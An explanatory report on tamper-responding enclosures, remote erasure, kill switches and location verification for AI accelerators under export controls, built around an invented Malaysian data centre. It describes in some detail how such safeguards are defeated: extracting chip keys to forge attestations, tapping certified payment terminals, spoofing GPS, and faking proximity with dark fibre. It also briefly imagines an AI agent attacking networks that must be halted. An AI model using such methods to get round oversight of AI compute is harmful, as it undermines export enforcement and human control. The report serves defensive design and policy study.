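# Tamper-triggered shutdown and remote erasure for controlled computers: design, reliability and known weaknesses

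## What these safeguards are and what they must do

A tamper-triggered shutdown is a mechanism inside a computer that stops, locks or erases the machine when someone opens it, moves it or uses it in a forbidden way. Remote erasure, or remote wipe, destroys a machine's data or keys on a command from elsewhere. Both developed from methods of protecting military codes. The chapter *Tamper Resistance* in Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes weighted naval codebooks that a crew could throw overboard before capture, and an American wartime cipher machine that came with thermite charges. Those measures worked only if someone was present and had time to act. Attackers kept capturing keys by surprise, so designers tried to automate the response, and some mechanical cipher machines cleared their key settings as soon as the case opened.

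The machines that carry such mechanisms today are controlled computing systems. One party, the holder, physically possesses the computer but may use it only within limits set by another party, the controller, and the safeguard enforces those limits. With a work phone, the employee is the holder and the employer is the controller. With the smartcard in a pay-television box, the viewer is the holder and the broadcaster is the controller.

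Ordinary computer security mostly assumes that the defender has the machine and that the attacker must get in over a network, through software. With a controlled computer, the possible attacker has the machine and can work on it directly, with as much time, privacy and electricity as they want. Anderson observes that if a computer cannot resist physical tampering, an attacker can change its software.

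Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey from IBM's research laboratory, distinguishes three layers of protection: logical security, the software that blocks unauthorised access; physical security, the barrier around the computer itself; and environmental security, the building with its guards, cameras and badge readers. In a controlled computing system, the guards work for the holder, and the software runs on a circuit board that the holder can rewire. The physical barrier therefore has to provide nearly all the protection, without help from anyone on site.

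### A data centre near Kuala Lumpur

This report uses one invented example throughout. A Malaysian-owned company runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur with 10,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. An American developer keeps an encrypted copy of one of its models on the data centre's storage servers. The location is realistic, since Malaysia's data-centre investment is concentrated in Johor and in the Klang Valley around Kuala Lumpur, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026).

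There are also legal limits. Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, with an exclusion for users headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This exclusion is the reason for making the company Malaysian. If the operator later rents out enough computing power to a company headquartered in China, chips already in the hall can need a new authorisation, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

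Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed the export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The site's holder therefore has two controllers. The US government limits the use of the chips, while the developer limits the use of the model by contract, and the two need different things from a safeguard.

Limits that exist only on paper leave much uncovered. Malaysia's trade minister told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, 2026). Congress may soon add a technical requirement through the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking measure. By early December, leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, 2026). As an example,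 suppose every accelerator left the factory with a safeguard already inside.

### Sensor, decision, action

In each of these safeguards, a sensor registers a break in the enclosure, a position or a pattern of use. Software, or sometimes only the wiring, then determines whether the reading counts as a violation. If it does, the safeguard acts, for example by shutting the computer down or erasing its data. A tripwire is a monitored condition that sets off a fixed response in this way. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) describes a program of that name, released on 2 November 1992, that checks a computer's files for unauthorised changes. In AI policy, a tripwire is a capability in an AI model that triggers a need for strong safety measures, as in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024).

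*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for AI chips in which a sealed enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets on both processors. It can also be set to blow many microscopic fuses on the accelerator, permanently disabling it.

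The same enclosure also holds a guarantee processor, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world, inspects what goes in and out, and can block work that breaks a set of rules. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper detection separate from this processor so that nobody can trigger the wipe remotely. The whole design is a proposal, and while they are confident that some version is feasible, they expect early versions to compromise on security.

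Each link needs power, which the computer's holder controls, and a sensor without power detects nothing. The designer can put a battery inside the enclosure or make the loss of power itself erase the data. Early key-storage modules took the second approach, using a switch under the lid that cut power to the memory holding the keys. Each link also depends on a secret or trusted key. Without one, a remote controller cannot tell a genuine reading from a fake, and anyone could forge the command to unlock.

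Only some protections against tampering both detect an attack and react to it. Tamper response does both, like a burglar alarm. Tamper resistance makes an attack hard, as a bank vault does, and tamper evidence leaves a trace for someone to find afterwards, like the seal on a medicine bottle.

Weingart points out that an owner who relies on tamper resistance alone may never learn of a break-in that leaves no obvious damage. Weight doesn't guarantee protection either, and he notes that thieves had taken to hauling away cash machines with towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the seals. At five minutes a seal, one inspector would need 833 hours, or about 104 working days, to check the 10,000 accelerators near Kuala Lumpur once. Tamper response suits a machine that is far from help, so it gets most of the attention when the controller and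 holder are on different continents. Unlike a seal, it can also trip falsely, causing a shutdown or erasure when nothing is wrong.

### Signatures, attestation and the root of trust

A public-key signature uses a pair of linked numbers: a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Someone who has only the public key can confirm that a signature fits a message but cannot, in practice, forge one. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails.

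In the example, signatures travel in both directions, and the keys need different protection in each. When the controller sends a command or a permission, the private key stays in the controller's own office and the accelerator contains only the public key. The holder may read that public key but must not be able to replace it with another. When the accelerator reports back, the private key is inside the accelerator, in the holder's building, and must stay secret for the life of the chip, which is much harder to arrange.

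Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. In a typical exchange, the controller sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software that runs it, combines the fingerprint with the random number, and signs the result. The controller then checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software version. Because the random number is different each time, a recorded answer from an earlier exchange fails the check.

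The fingerprint cannot be trusted if the component that takes it is corrupt. All other checking starts from this component, called the root of trust, and nothing else in the machine checks it. In many laptops and servers, the root of trust is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that supports disk encryption and secure boot. During secure boot, each piece of start-up software verifies the next before running it.

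An operator who extracted the private key from an accelerator could use it on an ordinary computer to produce valid attestations, even after the chip had been taken apart. This is why Petrie and colleagues make wiping the key part of the standard response to tampering and leave the fuses as an option. Without its key, the chip can no longer pass as intact, but it might still compute. Whether that matters depends on what the safeguard is for.

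### Erase, lock or stop

The developer of the encrypted model wants to keep it secret, so the safeguard should erase it. Destroying the key is enough, because the stored data is unreadable without it (cryptographic erasure). Locking the machine would be a poor substitute, because the model would still be inside and whoever held the machine could spend years trying to extract it.

The US government, as controller of the chips, wants to prevent their use. Erasing the model would not achieve this, because the operator could load another model on the same accelerators. The government needs a lock that leaves the hardware intact and that it can release after a false alarm. Locking is already distinct from erasure in commercial equipment. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes a key-storage module that locks after tampering until the appropriate authority clears it or someone resets the module.

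Safeguards may also have to stop harm in progress, such as an AI agent running in the hall that is breaking into other companies' networks. Stopping the agent is urgent, and erasure could destroy logs that investigators need. A kill switch is any mechanism, automatic or commanded, that stops a system from operating. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares it with the systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant under hazardous conditions. Policymakers have proposed requiring something similar for AI. The paper stresses that a switch can be narrow or broad, from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a data centre, with very different amounts of collateral damage.

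A safeguard will eventually lose power or contact with the controller, so the designer must decide in advance what happens then. The safeguard fails closed if the machine stops, and fails open if the machine keeps running. Whether failing closed is the cautious choice depends on the safeguard's purpose, though people often talk as if it always were.

For a secret, erasure is the safer way to fail. The key should be erased when the sensors lose power, because otherwise an attacker could get in by cutting the power. The developer can accept this as long as it has another copy of the model. If the copy near Kuala Lumpur were the only one, a flat battery would mean losing the model. Lost contact is a weaker reason to erase anything, because a network cable can break without anyone opening the case, and the sensors still work when it does.

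For denial of use, the safe state is a machine that is idle and intact. Lost contact matters a great deal here because the operator controls the cable. Suppose the link to 10,000 accelerators goes down for one day. If the accelerators fail closed at once, the operator loses 10,000 × 24 = 240,000 accelerator-hours, worth $480,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If they fail open, a dishonest operator can disconnect the cable and gain the same 240,000 accelerator-hours of unsupervised use.

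An expiring licence falls between the two. It is a signed permission stored on the chip, separate from the legal export licence, and it lapses unless the controller renews it. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar, a compulsory firmware update at an adjustable interval, such as three months. An operator that cut the cable just after a 90-day renewal would have 21.6 million accelerator-hours before the chips stopped. That seems a lot to concede. A shorter interval would reduce it but cause more outages.

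When a safeguard is meant to interrupt harm, the safe way for it to fail depends on the process it controls. Usually it should halt the process. But if the accelerators were running a service that a hospital relied on for emergencies, a halt could injure people, and a reduced service might be safer than none. A switch that works by sending a stop message fails open when the network fails, whatever its designer intended, because the machine keeps running until the message arrives.

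### Grading the attacker

How strong these safeguards must be depends on the resources of whoever holds the computer. The usual scale for grading those resources comes from a white paper that IBM issued in 1991 with one of its cryptographic modules, and Anderson reproduces it.

- Class 1, clever outsiders: intelligent people with limited knowledge of the system and moderately sophisticated equipment, who tend to exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one.
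- Class 2, knowledgeable insiders: people with specialised training, possible access to most of the system and often very good instruments.
- Class 3, funded organisations: teams of specialists with the most advanced tools and the money for in-depth analysis, who may recruit insiders.

On this scale, a typical microcontroller is designed to stop clever outsiders, while IBM's later 4758 module was certified against funded organisations. Anderson considers the classes a bit dated. Outsiders now rent equipment that once distinguished the top class, and that class now includes commercial competitors and university security teams as well as national laboratories.

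The operator near Kuala Lumpur starts in class 2 because its technicians have tools, training and daily access. It moves to class 3 if a government or a large company wants the chips badly enough, so Petrie and colleagues ask for enclosures that resist state-level attackers.

The grades don't account for the number of identical machines. Security engineers call it a class break when an attack developed on one device works on every device of the same type. For example, reverse engineering of remote car keys led to a notable rise in car theft. An attack that cost $10 million to develop would cost $1,000 per device if used on 10,000 accelerators. The operator could also ruin 50 chips while developing the attack, or 0.5% of its stock, and report them as ordinary hardware failures.

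## Detecting that the machine has been opened

IBM's 4758, on sale from August 1997, is an unusually well-documented example of a computer that reacts when someone opens it. It is a server expansion card with a small general-purpose computer sealed inside a package, where a bank, for example, can run the most sensitive part of its software. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, explain why they did not rely on tamper evidence to protect it. They feared that an expert could open, alter and reassemble a card so well that even trained analysts would not notice. The customer who unpacks the card usually has no such training, and may be the attacker.

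The design uses sensors as well as barriers, rather than relying on tamper resistance alone. The barriers around the computer make it hard for an attacker to get in without disturbing a sensor.

### The mesh

The main sensor is a mesh, a grid of fine conducting lines in a flexible sheet. A circuit monitors the lines for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity.

The spacing of the lines determines how small a hole the mesh can detect. Suppose the lines are 0.1 mm wide with 0.1 mm gaps. A hole narrower than 0.1 mm could pass between two lines, while a hole of 0.3 mm must cut through at least one line wherever it lands. Sizes in between may only cut partway through a line, so it helps to measure conductivity as well as check for breaks. If the designer adds a second layer, shifted sideways by 0.1 mm, its lines cover the gaps in the first. Every hole then touches a line, and any hole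 of 0.2 mm cuts through one.

A mesh protects only what it covers, so every connector, vent or seam is a possible gap. Smith and Weingart closed these gaps by folding the mesh around the package like gift wrap. They ran the wires out through a thin flexible cable between the folds, because a standard connector would have left an opening, and then set the wrapped package in a block of resin. The mesh lines are non-metallic and closely resemble the resin, so they are hard to find, and removing the resin without damaging them is nearly impossible. The mesh has several layers, and the outer ones may still be active while an attacker works on the inner ones.

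This wrapping traps heat. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) reports that heat limited how fast the components inside could run. A later card in the same family, the 4769, draws at most about 23 watts, according to IBM's installation manual (2021). Nvidia rates its H100 accelerator at up to 700 watts, about thirty times as much. An accelerator wrapped in the same way would need a metal plate or coolant pipes to carry the heat out, and the mesh would have to close tightly around them.

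### Temperature, voltage and radiation

An attacker who cannot avoid the mesh might try to stop the alarm from erasing the card's secrets. The 4758 keeps these secrets in static RAM, which needs continuous power to hold data. Severe cold or ionising radiation can make this memory keep its contents even after the power goes. The card therefore erases its secrets when the temperature falls below a preset level or it detects significant radiation.

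Voltage needs more care, because it drops whenever someone switches the server off. When it falls too low, the 4758 holds its processor in reset, a halted state, and the alarm circuit switches to battery power. Voltage above the upper limit counts as tampering. The card resets if its temperature exceeds the operating limit and triggers erasure if it exceeds the higher storage limit. It also generates its own internal clock signals, so the holder cannot cause errors by feeding it irregular ones.

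Any such design is vulnerable to conditions outside its sensors' range, and the countermeasure is to trip early, while the circuit can still act. If the memory cleared reliably down to −20 °C in tests, and the sensor could be wrong by 5 °C, the designer would have to set the trip point at −15 °C or warmer. A single sensor can also miss cold that affects only part of the module. For this reason, the 4765, a successor to the 4758, has temperature sensors both on the chip and outside it, according to IBM's security policy (2012).

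The 4765 also varies its response with the severity of the event. A "hard" tamper event erases the secrets and permanently disables the module. Hard events are penetration of the mesh, very high voltage, and a temperature that is far out of range or changing too fast. Moderately high voltage or a moderately abnormal temperature is a "soft" event, which only holds the module in reset until conditions return to normal. Pulling the card out of its slot sets a warning flag, and the customer's own software can then erase data or leave it intact.

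This grading would matter a great deal in the hall near Kuala Lumpur, where a cooling failure could overheat all 10,000 accelerators within the same hour. With a soft response, they would stop and then recover. If moderate overheating triggered erasure instead, one broken cooling system could disable the whole hall.

### Clearing the key

When a sensor trips, the alarm circuit in the 4758 connects the memory's power line to ground, which drains it almost at once. This is called crowbarring. The circuit also holds the rest of the card in reset and electrically isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current entering through them could keep the memory powered. The processor has no part in the erasure. Dyer and colleagues considered a software response too slow and unreliable, and an attack might stop the processor before it finished overwriting the memory.

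Only a small part of the storage has to be erased very quickly. In the 4765, the most important secret is a 256-bit key, held in a special memory chip that erases within microseconds. That key encrypts the module's 4,096-bit private signing key. Other memory chips lose their contents more slowly, but this matters less once the key that encrypts the stored secrets is gone.

Flash memory keeps its contents without power. Dyer and colleagues point out that no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee enough power to erase it, so anything secret in flash must also be encrypted under a key kept elsewhere. In the data centre, the developer's model might fill hundreds of gigabytes of storage, but the tamper response would need to erase only its 32-byte key.

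### Batteries and accidental trips

The alarm has to work while the server is switched off and while the card is in a crate or on a shelf. In the 4758, one battery powers both the sensors and the memory that holds the secrets, so removing the battery clears the memory even if no sensor reacts. The designer must still make sure that, as the battery fades, the sensors keep guarding the keys until the memory has lost its contents.

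The drawback is that a maintenance mistake looks the same as an attack. The 4769 runs on two coin cells mounted on the card, and a technician must connect a fresh battery before removing either, according to IBM's *Replacing coprocessor batteries*. If the protected memory loses power, the card loses the device key that proves it is genuine, and IBM offers no way to recover it. The customer also loses the master key and passwords stored there, unless it has kept copies elsewhere.

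If each accelerator in the hall near Kuala Lumpur had a similar arrangement, the hall would contain 20,000 coin cells. If technicians accidentally erased the keys of one accelerator in every 1,000, each round of battery replacements would disable 10 accelerators, worth $300,000 at an assumed $30,000 each. The developer could send its model again under a new key, but nobody could restore the lost device keys. Failing to replace the batteries in time would also disable accelerators. The 4769 warns of a low battery below 2.75 volts and treats the battery as dead below 2.0 volts, but someone has to read the warning and act on it.

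Transport causes false trips too. IBM specifies minimum temperatures of 1 °C for storing the 4769 and −34 °C for shipping it, and advises customers to keep the original packaging in case they need to move the card. Smith and Weingart thought false trips from cold storage and botched battery removals were more or less inevitable. If 0.5% of the accelerators tripped on the way to Malaysia, 50 would arrive dead, at a cost of $1.5 million. Insulated crates would reduce that number, and temperature recorders inside them would help to explain the remaining trips.

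The manufacturer could avoid most of these losses by arming the safeguard only on arrival. But then someone could alter the hardware in transit, and the safeguard would protect an already compromised machine. Smith and Weingart armed the 4758 as the last step of manufacturing, accepting that the card had to stay within its safe temperature range from then on.

The operator in the earlier example could ruin the same number of accelerators, fifty, while developing an attack, so the controller needs some way to tell accidental trips from practice attacks. The 4765 records which type of event tripped it, and after a trip it can start diagnostic software for a failure analysis. Earlier models had to be taken apart, which destroyed the evidence. But a module that has erased its signing key can no longer sign the record, so a distant controller cannot be sure that the record is genuine. The controller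 would probably have to insist on getting the dead units back.

Even with the unit in hand, a controller can't be certain that it is safe to reuse. Smith and Weingart call this problem basically unsolvable, because a determined attacker can see every part of an erased card and build a convincing copy. As a compromise, they designed a way for the manufacturer to revive a card, but only after destroying all its secrets and issuing a new certificate that could mark it as revived. The product's support team considered even this too risky to offer. The 4765 dropped revival, so it no longer has to preserve any secret when its tamper response is triggered. The commercial pressure to revive a $30,000 accelerator would be much stronger than for these cards.

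### Alternatives to a battery-backed mesh

A cover needs no battery if the key comes from the cover itself. The width of the mesh's lines and the thickness of its layers vary slightly in manufacture, so the electrical capacitance between the lines differs from one mesh to the next. A circuit can measure this capacitance and calculate a key from it. A mesh used this way is called a physical unclonable function. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues described such an envelope, B-TREPID, in 2018. The machine contains no key to steal while it is off. Drilling through the cover changes the measurements, so the next start-up produces the wrong key and the encrypted data stays unreadable.

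A circuit that calculates its key from measurements of the cover does not need coin cells, so a machine could sit in a warehouse for years. But temperature and ageing also change the measurements, so the circuit has to correct small errors. The more error it tolerates, the more an attacker can damage the cover without changing the key. The key is also in memory while the machine runs, so the cover still needs live monitoring during operation.

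Another approach is to spin the mesh around the protected computer while a motion sensor checks the rotation, as Götte and Scheuermann proposed in *Can't Touch This* (2022). An attacker can't easily work on a fast-moving mesh, and stopping it sets off the alarm, so the mesh can be simple and cheap. It can also have openings for air, because each opening passes any given point only briefly. This would help cool a hot accelerator. However, bearings wear out and the motor needs power even in storage, so maintaining ten thousand spinning covers would be a lot of work.

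Radio can monitor a whole server without being wrapped around it. Staat, Tobisch, Zenger and colleagues tested this in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022). One antenna inside the metal case transmits a signal and another receives it, and the reflections form a pattern that depends on everything in the case. Opening the lid or inserting a metal object changes the pattern. The method suits a server that needs vents and cables, but fans and temperature changes also disturb the signal, so the designer has to set a threshold that balances missed intrusions against false trips. The monitoring system also needs power while the server is in storage or transit.

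Apple's servers for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from customers' devices, have a simpler tamper switch. When Apple introduced the system in 2024, it said it took high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and activating the switch. It checked the servers again when they arrived at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring. A switch is cheap and doesn't trap heat, but it detects entry only through the opening it is attached to. Apple can accept this limitation because its own staff guard the building. The controllers of the accelerators near Kuala Lumpur have no such staff, and I would not expect a lid switch to stop the operator's technicians for long.

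### The levels of FIPS 140-3

Buyers who cannot test an enclosure themselves usually look for a certificate. FIPS 140-3, the main American standard for modules that protect keys, has four levels of physical security and takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790.

| Level | What the module must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | An opaque enclosure or coating that shows evidence of tampering |
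| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, protection against probing through openings, and a circuit that erases the keys when someone opens a cover or door; the maker must also add sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, or prove by testing that such conditions do not compromise the module |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

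The biggest step is from Level 3 to Level 4. A Level 3 module has to react when someone opens its door, but it doesn't have to detect a drill coming through the wall. IBM sold the 4758 in versions for both levels. The Level 4 version earned the world's first certificate at that level, under the original FIPS 140-1 (Smith, Perez and colleagues, *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*).

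Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, stopped being active on 21 September 2026, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the programme, now keeps them on a historical list. They include NIST's *Certificate #4079*, the Level 4 certificate of the 4769. US agencies should not buy new modules from that list, but they can keep using ones they already have after assessing the risk. The 4769's mesh works as well as it did before, and the change of status doesn't mean that anyone has broken the module.

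A certificate also covers only the parts that the laboratory examined, which for the 4765 were the hardware and the lowest layers of software. The operating system and applications needed separate validation, and IBM notes that their level limits the level of the whole module. A Level 4 enclosure can therefore contain an application that exposes its key.

### Certified payment terminals

*Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009), a shorter version of work first published in 2008, shows how much certification can miss. The Cambridge University researchers examined two of the most widely used card terminals in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each.

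Visa had approved both terminals. Its scheme required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions. One was that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, and another was that inserting a PIN-stealing device would take more than ten hours. The British banks' trade association, APACS, had also approved the Ingenico terminal after an evaluation based on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing security products.

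Neither terminal met any of Visa's four conditions, although both had substantial protection. The Ingenico model contained a lid switch, a mesh layer in its circuit board and a processing module wrapped in a second mesh and set in resin. Both models appeared to protect the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well. But the customer's PIN and card details travelled between the card and the processor on a line outside the best-protected area, and the banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not encrypt the PIN. Using a paperclip on one terminal and a needle on the other, the researchers could record enough data to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card, without setting off the alarm.

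The designers had protected the banks' keys but left the customers' secrets exposed as they passed between components, which was a bigger problem than the individual sensors. Drimer and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a compact, cheap terminal that fully protected this connection, so the laboratories may have been testing against a requirement that no product could meet. The researchers recommend encrypting the PIN and changing the card data on the chip so that a thief cannot use it to make a working magnetic stripe.

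Drimer and colleagues also blame the incentives. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so it has a reason to pick the cheapest and least demanding one. The banks approved the terminals, but customers often bore the losses because banks accused them of carelessness with their PINs. APACS replied that the attack was harder than the researchers described and uneconomical for criminals, and that very few terminals in Britain had been compromised. The researchers cite a court case in which a man was convicted of £2 million of fraud involving altered terminals.

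The Ingenico terminal had been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria but not "certified". Certification would have brought a published report and oversight by a government body. APACS had instead relied on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. Few shopkeepers could have known the difference between the two terms, but GCHQ, the British authority, did not object to the word "evaluated".

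The immediate changes were small. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* records that APACS refused to withdraw its approval. The Common Criteria website renamed its "List of Evaluated Products" the "Certified Product List". The card industry's own standards have changed more since then, though the study may not be the reason. The PCI Security Standards Council, the industry body that now approves terminals, replaced three separate testing programmes with one set of requirements, according to its *Point of Interaction (POI) Modular Security Requirements v4.1* (2015). Its approvals also expire. Under its *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025), version 6 of the requirements closed to new approvals on 30 June 2026, and existing approvals last until April 2032.

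For the accelerators near Kuala Lumpur, a buyer should therefore ask where each secret travels as well as which level the enclosure has reached. The developer's model starts on a storage server, crosses a network and enters the accelerator's memory. If it is decrypted on the storage server, a Level 4 enclosure around the accelerator does not protect it before it gets there. The model has to stay encrypted until it is inside the enclosure, and the key has to arrive there encrypted too.

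## Checking where the machine is

Smugglers can move an accelerator without opening it. If the operator near Kuala Lumpur flew 500 intact accelerators to Shenzhen, in southern China, no tamper mesh would break and no keys would be erased. The US government therefore needs another way to detect that the accelerators have moved.

Shipping papers are a poor guide to where a server is. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China under documents for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Ideally, the chip itself would provide evidence of its location, even though the possible smuggler controls the building, the power and the network cable.

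### Timing a reply

The most promising method is to time a message. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number to sign, as in attestation, and records how long the reply takes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this delay-based location verification. Others call it ping-based, after the short test messages network engineers send.

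The time limits the distance because nothing in the cable travels faster than light does. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond (ms). The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in ms

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, and the chip's reply arrives after 5 ms. The chip must then be within 500 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a message would need at least 26 ms to get there and back.

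The check relies only on the landmark's clock, so the operator can't fool it by changing the time on its own machines. The operator also can't reply early, because nobody can sign the random number before receiving it. Forwarding the number to a chip in Shenzhen doesn't help either, because the message still has to travel all the way to the chip and back.

The 5 ms reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the area within 500 km of Singapore also includes Singapore itself and much of Sumatra. A second landmark can narrow the area. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 1 ms, the chip is within 100 km of that city, and all the land within that distance is Malaysian.

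For export control, though, the government mainly wants to know that the chip is not in China, which is much easier to establish than the location of a chip that could be anywhere. IAPS treats the two as separate problems. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so any reply in under 20 ms rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A chip that really is near Kuala Lumpur needs at least 3 ms to reply, which leaves about 17 ms for other delays.

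Indirect routes are one cause of delay. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travels 11,050 km, while the direct distance is about 7,500 km, so a landmark that timed it would get an upper limit on the distance almost 50% greater than the true figure.

The chip also needs time to sign, and a 10 ms signature would add 1,000 km to the limit. A designer can avoid this by moving the slow work outside the timed part. The chip and the landmark first agree on a secret. During the timed part, the chip does only a very quick calculation with that secret, and it sends the full signature afterwards.

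### Fast replies, slow replies and stolen keys

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the landmark in Singapore waits 40 ms for a reply, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The network may have been busy, or the operator may have delayed the reply to make the chip look farther away, which is always possible. The operator cannot make the chip look closer than the speed of light allows.

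Delay-based checks suit a rule that a chip must stay near a certain place, but they cannot enforce a rule that it must stay away from one, because a chip in the forbidden place could delay its answers. They also have trouble telling nearby places apart. IAPS gives the example of Gdańsk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. The difference in delay is 1 ms, which ordinary variations in traffic could hide. Malaysia is easy to distinguish from China because the two are so far apart.

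Some systems try to locate a chip more precisely by estimating distance from typical delays instead of the physical limit. According to IAPS, recent methods have a median error of under 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. But an attacker can beat a typical delay. IAPS warns that someone could use dark fibre, which is spare cable, as a private line that avoids the usual detours and congestion. A chip at the far end would then look closer than it was.

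Radio signals can beat the fibre limit because they travel through air and space at nearly 300,000 km a second. A cautious controller would therefore allow 150 km per millisecond of round trip. The 5 ms reply then gives a limit of 750 km, and the reply that rules out Hainan has to arrive within about 13 ms instead of 20 ms. More honest chips will fail this stricter test. IAPS experimented with real network timings and found that chips fairly close to a landmark would often reply too slowly, perhaps in more than half of cases. An honest chip near Kuala Lumpur would still have about 10 ms to spare.

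A network location check is no stronger than the physical protection that keeps the chip's key secret, because the response time shows only that something holding the key is nearby. Someone who extracted the key could use a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for an accelerator in Shenzhen.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI accelerator) by small differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A real system would need to recognise a chip after years of heavy use, distinguish it from thousands of others of the same model, and reject a computer that imitated its fingerprint.

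### Satellites, inspectors and sworn statements

The alternatives differ a lot in cost and in how much they rely on the operator's honesty.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and a clear signal for each machine | Someone can imitate the signal cheaply, and it may not reach indoors |
| Internet address | Almost nothing | Traffic can pass through another country |
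| Timed reply | Under $1 million to set up and run for several years, by IAPS's estimate | Depends on the chip's key, and on the chip being switched on and connected |
| Video walkthrough | Some staff time | The operator can stage or fake the video |
| Site inspection | Travel and staff for every visit | Shows only where the chips were that day |
| Sworn statement | Almost nothing | Relies on the honesty of the person making it |

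Satellite positioning is the most precise method, accurate to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and researchers have built equipment that imitates them for about $200. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Satellite positioning might be good enough for checking a company that would never risk being caught faking its location, but it is a weak basis for export control.

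Internet addresses are similarly weak evidence of location. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which need a US licence for export to China, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that traffic could have passed through China while the hardware was elsewhere. A signed and timed reply to a server in Singapore could have ruled out China, but none was available.

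A sworn statement of where chips are can be wrong because the signer doesn't know or because someone is cheating. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, is under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling to China, and denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg has reported that the sales to Megaspeed that Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

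Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared these methods in two reports in September 2026. It concluded that timed replies and physical inspections were the best, and that timed replies were more cost-effective. It recommended using timed replies for most checks and adding a small number of inspections.

An inspector can detect missing accelerators by checking a small sample, if the sample is chosen at random. If the operator has moved 500 of its 10,000 accelerators, or 5%, an inspector who asks to see 60 has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 50 are gone, the chance falls to 26%. The inspector should also have each accelerator sign a random number on the spot, because a label with the right serial number is easy to print.

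IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a similar combination, with timed replies as the first check and a video call or visit when something looks odd. That seems sensible for the hall near Kuala Lumpur, because a slow reply is poor evidence of smuggling but can be a good reason to send someone to look.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from Nvidia, is the closest thing to such a system in commercial use. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI accelerators, introduced the service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026.

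The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data about the accelerators, such as their temperature, power use and errors, to an online service that Nvidia runs. The customer can then see its whole fleet on a dashboard, which Nvidia says can group servers into zones that share a physical or cloud location. Zones are useful for managing a fleet, but a zone the customer has set up is not independent evidence of where the servers are.

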